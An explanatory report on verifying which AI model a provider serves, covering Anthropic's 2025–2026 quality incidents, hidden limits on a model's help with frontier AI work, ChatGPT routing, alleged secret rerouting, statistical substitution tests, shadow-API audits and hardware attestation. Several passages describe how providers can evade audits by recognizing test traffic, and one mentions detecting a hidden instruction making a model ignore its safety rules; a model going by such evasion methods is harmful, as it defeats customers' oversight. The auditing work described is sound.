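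On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never have appeared, so a few people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The hardest bug to find affected how the software chooses each token (a word or part of a word). A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks from among the likeliest. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the likeliest tokens. A flaw in the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. As a result, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the flaw, and Anthropic removed the workaround in August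 2025 because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

All this happened to models whose names and weights had not changed. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic owns the weights and the servers and still needed weeks to find the cause, so a customer who saw only the answers had little chance of finding it. But customers did notice that something was wrong before Anthropic's tests detected it.

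Anthropic also wrote that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account of the bugs makes this claim easier to believe, but customers couldn't check it.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users had the same suspicion again the following spring. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes developers who found that Claude ignored instructions, took shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work. A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude Code had begun editing files after reading much less of the surrounding code. The analysis described the tool as "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

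Many users guessed that Anthropic was short of computing power and was degrading its models to save it. The company had suffered outages and had tightened usage limits at peak hours. It denied degrading its models to meet demand.

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gave three causes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses made the tool seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
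- On 26 March, it tried to save users money by clearing Claude's old reasoning once when they returned to a session after an hour away. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. One test later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

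Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A developer who called the same model directly with their own settings would have seen none of these changes, because they were all in the product built around the model.

The explanation accounts for much of what users reported. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, complained that Claude was sloppy even with effort set to maximum. The lower default effort setting can't have caused that, but the bug that erased reasoning could have. The explanation fits Laurenzo's analysis less well, because the decline described there began in late February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread some of its data, since Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning. Outsiders couldn't check whether he was right without seeing that reasoning.

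Outsiders also could not tell why Anthropic had lowered the model's reasoning effort. A model that reasons less answers faster and uses less computing power, so the change would have looked the same whether Anthropic was responding to impatient users or to a shortage of chips.

Anthropic and users also disagreed about whether the company had disclosed the change. Anthropic pointed to a change log entry and a pop-up in the tool, but many users said the company had never drawn their attention to the change. Nolan calls the change quiet.

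### The hidden limits on Fable 5

In its April explanation, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Less than seven weeks later, it released a model that it had deliberately set to give some users worse answers.

Anthropic disclosed most of Claude Fable 5's safeguards when it launched the model on 9 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that day that certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

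The exception was on page 13 of the system card, the long safety document published with the model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day. It covered requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. For these requests, the card said, the safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic would instead limit its effectiveness by methods such as these:

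- changing the prompt before the model reads it
- using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behavior in a chosen direction
- applying parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights to alter the model's behavior

Although the public knew about the limits, users would not know when one applied to them. An engineer who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly weak answer may spend a week on it, or drop a good idea because the answer made it look unworkable. Fable 5 also cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so some customers could have paid extra for help that Anthropic had weakened.

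Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, so the burden on those organizations could be heavy. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share.

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it set the limits because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. A spokesperson also cited national security, saying Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimize their chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

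Goldman collected several different complaints from critics. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, thought that concentrating these abilities in one place would slow science.

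Two days of public anger led Anthropic to change the policy. On Wednesday 10 June it apologized and promised the same visible fallback to Opus 4.8 that its biology and hacking filters used, and on 11 June it revised the system card. A day later, the model went offline under the US government's order.

The change addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's or Neyshabur's objections, because Anthropic still restricted the same requests and kept the unrestricted model for itself. Willison welcomed the new visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

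The revised card's changelog records the change, but the card now describes only the visible version of the safeguard. Readers who want the original wording have to find it quoted elsewhere, such as by Willison or in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic did keep a section on how the hidden version affected the model, and reports there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

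Users can complain about a safeguard's mistakes when they can see them. Fable 5's biology filter blocked many harmless questions at launch, and users could see when it did. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had also said that its hidden safeguard would produce very few false alarms, but no outsider could have counted them.

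### Routing in ChatGPT

OpenAI's disputes over switching came from sending messages to different models, which is easier to detect in principle than weakening one model from within.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the ChatGPT version was a group of models, some cheaper and weaker than others, with a router choosing among them. Many people thought it was a single model. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) notes that OpenAI had described the router in its launch post and listed the variants in its system card. Sam Altman had presented the router as a way to fix a "very confusing mess" of model choices. Users complained of uneven quality and a loss of control, and some suspected a trick. OpenAI said it had fixed faults in the routing.

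A router can reserve slow, expensive reasoning for the questions that need it. But two users who both say "GPT-5 got this wrong" may be talking about different models, and readers who try to repeat a reviewer's test may get a different model from the one the reviewer used.

In September 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to a more cautious model, as it had announced it would, even when a subscriber had selected another. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn this off or easily tell when it happened, and one called the model menu "basically UI theater."

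OpenAI had a better reason for this than Anthropic had for its hidden limits, which were meant to give certain users less useful answers. OpenAI wanted people in distress to get more suitable answers. But it could have put a label on each switched message, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology and hacking filters, without losing any of the safety benefit.

### The allegation against Moonshot

A provider could also answer under its own name with a competitor's model. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese rivals of doing this. *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports the allegation that they secretly redirected users' requests to Anthropic instead of answering them with their own software. *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (Free Press Journal, 2026) names DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes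 the Kimi models. Anthropic claims that the labs used thousands of fraudulent accounts, passed off Claude's answers as their own, and exposed sensitive military and government data in the process.

This is one company's accusation against its competitors. Anthropic can see which accounts sent it requests and what the requests contained. To show that those requests came from Kimi's customers, it would have to match them to traffic on Moonshot's systems, which it does not control.

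If the allegation is true, complaints about quality would have been a poor way to discover the switch, since the substitute may have been better than the model customers chose. The harm would be that a customer who trusted Moonshot with a confidential document would have unknowingly sent it to a company in another country.

### Change logs and response fields

A dated change log helps engineers find out why something broke. If the charity's chatbot starts giving vague answers on 5 March and the log shows that the provider lowered the default effort on 4 March, the charity can raise the setting that afternoon. Without the entry, it might spend days rewriting its prompts. But few customers read every entry in a log, let alone page 13 of a 319-page document, so they are much more likely to see a notice attached to the affected answer.

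For software, that notice can be a field in the API response naming the model that ran. When a customer has turned on automatic fallback for Fable 5, Anthropic records any fallback in the response. A field like this would have shown which messages ChatGPT rerouted for safety.

A response field naming the model would not have revealed the original limits on Fable 5, because it would have correctly read "Fable 5". It would also have been correct throughout the Claude Code troubles. To catch such changes, the response would have to report the reasoning effort, the version of any hidden instructions, the numerical precision and every safeguard that acted on the request. Providers could add most of this with little effort, though they would resist giving details that help people get around their filters.

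Providers also can't report a fault they haven't found. In *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of that summer's incident, Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the routing error began.

Disclosure makes deception riskier because a false entry in a change log is a written statement that a former employee can contradict and a court can examine. That risk may deter a company with a reputation to protect. But logs and response fields, like the route receipt that Schmalbach proposes, are still the provider's own account. A company willing to sell Claude's answers as its own would presumably put its own model's name in the field, and its customers could test only the answers.

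## Testing from outside which model is answering

Customers can study a model's answers without the provider's help. One answer is little evidence, but a few hundred answers to the same questions show how often the model gives each reply, and those frequencies differ between models. Anyone who has the reference weights, a trusted copy of the named model, can run that copy on the same questions and compare the frequencies. Most research has tested open-weights models, because anyone can download the reference weights and many companies sell access to the same model.

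### The two-sample test

Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to the reference weights. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers came from the same model, meaning that for every prompt, the API gives each possible answer with the same probability as the reference weights do. The tester calculates a number that measures the difference between the two sets, and rejects the null hypothesis if that number is larger than chance would usually produce.

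A large number sometimes arises by chance, so the test will occasionally flag an honest provider. The probability of this is the false alarm rate, which the tester chooses in advance, usually 5% or 1%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real substitution. Both figures are needed to judge a test, because one that never flags any provider has no false alarms but also no power.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The true model answers A 70% of the time, which the tester knows from running the reference weights many times. A cheaper substitute answers A 60% of the time. The tester looks only for too few As (a one-sided test) and wants a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. The number of queries this takes is

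n = [(1.645 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 136

The 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate. The square roots measure how much the answers vary by chance. In 136 answers, an honest provider would return about 95 As and a provider running the substitute about 82. If the tester raises the alarm at 86 or fewer As, an honest provider will set it off about one time in twenty and the substitute about four times in five. A tester who doesn't already know the 70% figure must also estimate it, which takes about 280 answers each from the genuine model and the provider being tested.

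Suppose the provider sends only a tenth of its traffic to the substitute. The API then answers A 69% of the time, the gap shrinks to one percentage point, and the test needs about 13,000 queries. That is roughly a hundred times as many as if all the traffic went to the substitute, because the formula squares the gap. The provider is therefore much harder to catch, but it gives up nine-tenths of the savings.

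Real answers run to many words, so testers need a way to compare whole texts. A common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a string kernel k, a score for how alike two pieces of text are. If y and y′ are two answers from the reference weights, z and z′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over many such pairs, then

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

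The tester adds together the average similarity within each of the two sets of answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages differ only by chance, so the result is close to zero.

With a simple kernel that gives 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the MMD in the example with A and B is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. *AgentProv* (2026), which describes a test for models that choose among software tools, points out that with a fixed list of options this equals the sum of the squared differences in frequency, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With a tenth of the traffic substituted, the MMD falls to 0.0002.

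To find out how large an MMD could arise by chance, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, computes the MMD again, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. If the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

### Tests that use the reference weights

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) built a test of this kind with a kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. They asked five open models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia by up to 50 tokens each time. With ten answers per snippet, the test's median power was 77.4% against versions altered by quantization or watermarking, which nudges a model's word choices so that software can later recognize its text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals, a difference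 few customers would mind. It nearly always detected a swap for a different model, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs of Llama models.

In summer 2024 they ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints (each is one company's offering of one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. To be fair to providers, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, but a different sampling setting could also cause that, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints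 all passed. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so skeptics can rerun the audit.

A tester who asks the same 25 questions again and again sends traffic that looks like a test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each question only once and take their questions from real conversations with ChatGPT. The test works like this:

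1. The tester sends 100 prompts to the API and gets one answer to each.
2. For every prompt, the tester generates 100 answers from the reference weights.
3. The tester scores all 101 answers by how far down the reference model's list of likely next words their words tend to come.
4. The tester notes where the API's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.

If the API runs the same model, each answer is equally likely to get any rank, so the 100 ranks spread out evenly. If it runs another model, the ranks tend to bunch up. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are.

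Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank-based test's power over every level of substitution, from none of the traffic to all of it. Against 4-bit versions of three small open models, the rank-based test averaged 0.39 to 0.64 and the MMD test averaged 0.21 to 0.63. Against 8-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 0.16. Both were good at detecting a hidden instruction meant to make the model ignore its safety rules, with the rank-based test averaging at least 0.86.

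The rank-based test is also less sensitive to formatting. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time, while the rank-based test rarely did. Hugging Face's service appeared to be dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test mostly stopped flagging the model.

An honest provider may also choose its own temperature (how random the sampling is), penalize repeated words or add a default system prompt. These choices can change answers by more than the small allowance, ε, in Zhou and colleagues' definition of identity. In *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies adjusted the MMD and rank-based tests to accept 16 or more legitimate configurations of a model. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test ever caught a provider that substituted 10% of its answers.

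The company's own test measures how improbable each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch, such as a change in temperature, then counts the answers that still look unusually improbable. On 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, it detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings when another model wrote 10% of the answers.

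That is far fewer than the 13,000 queries in the example with A and B, because longer answers carry more information. An "A" from the substitute looks the same as an "A" from the claimed model, so substitution shows only in the totals. But a paragraph may contain words that the claimed model would almost never choose, so some of the 20 substituted answers in a batch of 200 can stand out individually. The test doesn't always work, however. With ordinary user settings, it never detected 10% substitution by the previous release of the same model when the developer served that release, but it did 69% of the time when another company served it.

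### Tests that work without the weights

Fingerprinting identifies which known model a set of answers most resembles. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents a method designed for security work, since an attacker who knows which model an app uses can tailor an attack to it. A tester sends the app eight questions, and a trained classifier compares the answers with those of 42 known model versions. The classifier picks the right version more than 95% of the time, even when the app adds its own system prompt or looks up documents.

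The best questions get different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different settings. Asking a model its name is a poor choice. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Google's Gemma 7B that it was LaMDA, an older Google model. Asking about the size of its training set works better, because each model tends to make up a different answer. The main limitation is that a classifier choosing from a fixed list will always pick a model on the list, even if the real one isn't there. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that stores signatures of new models, but it can identify a model only after someone has recorded its signature.

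A tester can also use the developer's own API in place of reference weights, which is useful when a customer buys a closed model through a reseller. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the reseller's service to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colors. Models pick some options more often than others even when told to choose at random, so the test works like the example with A and B, but with more options. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the results with 5,000 answers collected earlier from the official API.

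Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. For the four they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. But it often rejected the right model when the reseller had changed the settings. With GPT-6 Sol, larger changes, such as adding a long block of neutral text before the question, made the test reject it every time. After a rejection, the customer should therefore ask the reseller about its settings before accusing it of swapping the model.

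If an API returns log-probabilities (the model's scores for each possible next word), a tester can learn much more from them than from the chosen word alone. In the example with A and B, a tester who could see "70%" and "60%" would need only a few queries instead of 136.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send an API the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the log-probabilities from one date to another. These vary slightly between requests even when nothing has changed, so they average them over several requests first. In experiments on five small open models, this could detect a single step of extra training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of changed models from unchanged ones, their method scored 0.915 and the MMD test 0.670.

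The method is cheap enough to run all the time. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found about two likely changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and fewer than one at another, Chutes. But the method needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter returned, and a provider can avoid the checks by no longer returning them.

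| Method | What the tester needs | Requests and cost | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test (Gao and colleagues) | Reference weights or earlier answers | About 250 requests, under $1 | Checking resellers; detecting change |
| Rank-based test (Zhu and colleagues) | Reference weights | 100 requests, plus 10,000 answers generated locally | None |
| Counting odd answers (*API-TAIL*) | Reference weights | 200 requests, under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes of computing on one chip | None |
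| Fingerprinting (Pasquini and colleagues) | Recorded answers from known models | 8 requests | Naming the closest known model |
| Multiple-choice test (Miao and colleagues) | Access to the official API | 250 requests, $0.003 to $0.048, plus a one-time 5,000 for the reference | Checking resellers |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | An API that returns log-probabilities | One token an hour, about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices | Detecting change |

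### The audit of shadow APIs

People in countries where OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do not sell access often turn to unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs and count only those that sell access on their own credentials without documenting where they get it. They searched the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences for the addresses of such services, then looked for the same addresses in other projects on GitHub. They found 17 services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services have since shut down.

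Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular shadow APIs in depth. Each offered the same eight models, and the researchers compared all 24 endpoints with the official APIs. The largest drop in accuracy was on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised, and another three to the right model but less closely than the official version.

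According to Zhang and colleagues, a lower score or a failed MMD test shows that a service does not reproduce the official one, but not why. They treat only a fingerprint that matches a specific other model as evidence of a swap, and they say that even a match does not prove a swap or show that anyone meant to deceive.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in accuracy, yet its fingerprint was correct on all three services. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning turned down or off to save money. A customer who checked only the fingerprint would have trusted a service that got most of the medical questions wrong.

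Some of the fingerprint results are hard to believe. Two services' versions of GPT-5 were identified as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. A model that small is very unlikely to score that high. Their answers also matched GLM-4-9B poorly, at distances of 21 and 24 from its fingerprint, while the official GPT-5 was at a distance of 13 from its own. The services may have been running another strong model that was not on the list, or GPT-5 with unusual settings. Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which probably wouldn't save a service money.

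To check their tools, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three serving the model they claimed to serve and three serving a different one. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the swaps. The MMD test had a false alarm rate of about 5% and missed 19% of the swaps. These error rates are too low to account for 11 failures out of 24, but a test with six known models is easier than one where the real model could be anything. The audit gives strong evidence that results obtained through these services can't safely be attributed to the official model, but weaker evidence about which models the services ran instead.

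### Small changes, noise and dishonest providers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for model substitutions that outside tests would miss. The simplest was quantization. They trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four open models from text written by the models' 8-bit versions, and the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart.

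Exam scores hardly help either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% and its 8-bit version 77.84%. If each question counts as a separate draw, then by the formula from the example with A and B, confirming a gap this small would take nearly 100,000 questions, and the whole exam has 14,042. For many customers, a change this hard to detect doesn't matter much. But they are still paying for something they did not get, and the change could affect the tasks they care about more than it affects exam scores.

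Detection is even harder when a provider substitutes only some of the answers. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5%, which was also its false alarm rate. The test was therefore no more likely to flag a cheating provider than an honest one.

Ordinary numerical noise hides other changes. With randomness turned off, two copies of a model should write identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several APIs and to their own copies of the same two models, and the answers never matched exactly. Different chips and serving software do the arithmetic slightly differently, and one different word early on can change everything after it. Log-probabilities also shifted when the researchers changed the chip or the software.

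A later version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted hardware instead. Noise doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because Chauvin and colleagues handled it by averaging and could still detect very small changes in a model. But averaging requires a baseline recorded on the same service, because a tester who compares an API with a copy on different chips can't easily tell the chips' effect from a small change to the weights.

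The warning is more convincing for dishonest providers. A provider that recognizes a test can treat it differently from ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show what other customers receive. Questions that look like normal use are harder to recognize as a test, but Zhu and colleagues have not confirmed that theirs would go unnoticed. A failed test is therefore better evidence than a passed one. A failure needs an explanation, even if the cause turns out to be a harmless setting, whereas a provider may pass because it is honest, because it was lucky, or because it recognized the test.

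### Detecting change in a closed model

When a customer buys a closed model directly from its developer, outsiders have no reference weights or more official API to compare it with, so they can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), the tester queries the API at the start, queries it again later, and decides whether the unknown weights behind it are still the same.

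The housing charity could do this for its tenants' chatbot by recording a few hundred answers on launch day and asking the same questions again every week. At a 5% false alarm rate, weekly tests would produce two or three false alarms a year on average even if nothing changed, so the charity should repeat any failed test before acting on it. Log-probabilities would make the check much cheaper if the provider returned them. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them for up to 20 possible words at each step and Anthropic returned none.

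A weekly test would probably detect a new default setting or a retrained model. It would have had difficulty detecting the routing error that affected Claude in August 2025, which at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. If the misrouted answers had differed from the normal ones as much as the substitute's answers do in the example with A and B, detecting the error at the initial rate would have taken about two million queries. Even in the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, detection would have taken about 5,000 queries within that hour.

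A change in the answers doesn't show that the provider broke a promise, because even with a snapshot, a change to the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling software could alter them. If the answers stay the same, the charity learns only that the service is consistent. If the provider had been running a cheaper model since launch day, the charity's baseline would have come from that model, and every later test would pass. To confirm which model is answering, the charity would need evidence from the provider's side, such as a statement signed by the chip that runs the model.

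## Hardware attestation of the model that ran

Some server chips contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the chip encrypts and which even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, the TEE sends a user a signed report of what it has loaded. Cloud companies offer this mainly to assure customers that their data stays private, but the same report can identify a model.

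### How remote attestation works

Suppose the housing charity wants to confirm that its tenants' chatbot runs on a particular model.

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. The provider never learns the secret key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads, including the firmware, the operating system and the program that runs the model. These hashes are called measurements.
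3. The program loads the weights into protected memory and hashes them too.
4. The charity sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
5. The TEE signs the hashes together with the nonce and returns the report.
6. The charity's software checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the hashes with values it already trusts.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the statement about the weights as

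σ = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce)

where Sign uses the secret key. Without the nonce, a provider could save a report from a day when it ran the right model and send it again after switching to a cheaper one.

The chip measures the program, which then measures the weights. A dishonest program could load one file and report the hash of another, so outsiders can trust the hash of the weights only if they can trust the program that computed it.

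### What must be published first

The charity can use the report only if it has reference values to compare the hashes with, one for the weights and another for the software.

Anyone can compute the hash of an open-weights model from the download. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish a commitment to the weights at release. Customers of a reseller could then check that they were getting the developer's file. The developer's own customers would learn only that today's weights are the ones it committed to, which might not be the ones that produced its published test scores.

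Customers can't tell what the software does from its hash alone. The developer can publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes such an arrangement for the AI company's encrypted hosting service, with the approved measurements in a signed public release.

With both values in place, attestation would reveal the switch to 8-bit weights that Cai and colleagues could not detect from a model's text. But even a harmless bug fix changes the software's hash, so the provider must publish new values with every update and customers must decide whether to accept them.

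### Tying one answer to the model

A provider could produce reports from a server that runs the promised model but send the charity's questions to another server. To prevent this, the TEE creates an encryption key pair when it starts and puts the public key in its signed report. The charity encrypts its questions with that key, so only the attested machine can read them. Cohere's service works this way.

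The TEE can also sign each answer, which gives the charity a record to show someone else later. Duddu and He's version is

σ = Sign(Hash(system prompt, input record, model record, answer), nonce)

The input record is an earlier signed statement about the question, and the model record is an earlier signed statement about the weights. The system prompt can stay secret if its owner has published a cryptographic commitment to it.

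Asking the hardware for a signature on every answer is slow, so Duddu and He use two shortcuts. One is a Merkle tree, which lets a single signature cover many answers. With four customers, the TEE hashes each customer's request and answer into one value, giving L₁ to L₄, and has the hardware sign only

root = Hash(Hash(L₁, L₂), Hash(L₃, L₄))

The third customer receives L₄ and Hash(L₁, L₂), recomputes the root and checks the signature, without seeing anybody else's text. The other shortcut is a temporary signing key made inside the TEE. The hardware attests to this key once, and the key is then used to sign everything else.

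In one of Duddu and He's tests, with two to six participants, measuring and signing took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant with the hardware key and about half a millisecond with the temporary key. Hashing the weights took about a minute for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but the server does that only once, when it starts.

### The cost on current chips

Running the model inside a TEE adds more overhead than signing the reports. Most of it comes from encrypting traffic between the main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, and between GPUs when the model runs on several.

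Three studies measured how much this confidential mode reduces the number of tokens a server produces per second. Cai and colleagues tested an NVIDIA H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) also tested an H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

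| Study | Hardware and model | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100, Llama 3 8B, one request at a time | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | One H100, Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3 30B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |

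Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed instead of the faster one. The first token also took 22% to 28% longer to arrive.

Software settings explain much of the variation on the B200. Each command from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, and confidential mode made it take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, it took only 4% longer. Servers with standard settings lost 30% to 40% of their speed, while well-configured ones lost 1% to 3%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and they did not time attestation itself. Even so, if a large provider can get close to 3%, the slowdown is a weak excuse for not offering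 attestation.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Converge Digest, each server presents an attestation to the user's device, which can check the server's software against a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot alter old ones without leaving evidence. In its 2024 announcement, reposted on ComputerBase, Apple promised to publish every production software image within 90 days of its entry in the log.

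The log makes it harder to target a single user, because Apple would have to list any spying version of the software where outsiders can find it. Without the log, Apple could approve such a version for one user's server, and the attestation would still pass. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, inspect it, and check that the log is consistent. Apple also pays people who find flaws.

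In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of this work would move to Google's data centers, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the fleet. Where a compromised part could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor would not be enough to defeat it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the Google rollout was still a preview and that Apple was still running its own servers alongside it.

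Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) shows that attestation can work in a mass-market product. Its core requirements cover privacy, such as keeping no user data after a request and giving staff no special access, but not which model answers.

### Attestation through model APIs

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI models in use, based on the documentation of Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. As of September 2026, none of the four offered attestation through its model API, and none appears to have added it since. Amazon and Google rent out trusted execution environments, where a customer can run an open model and check the attestation report, but customers who call Claude, GPT or Gemini through these APIs get no such report. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks that if the law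 required attestation, they could comply within two to three years.

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference with the security company Pattern Labs, but customers cannot check anything with a design alone. Google went further in 2025 by launching Private AI Compute, a service for private use of its Gemini models. Google had an outside auditor examine the design for the first release and promised more attestation later.

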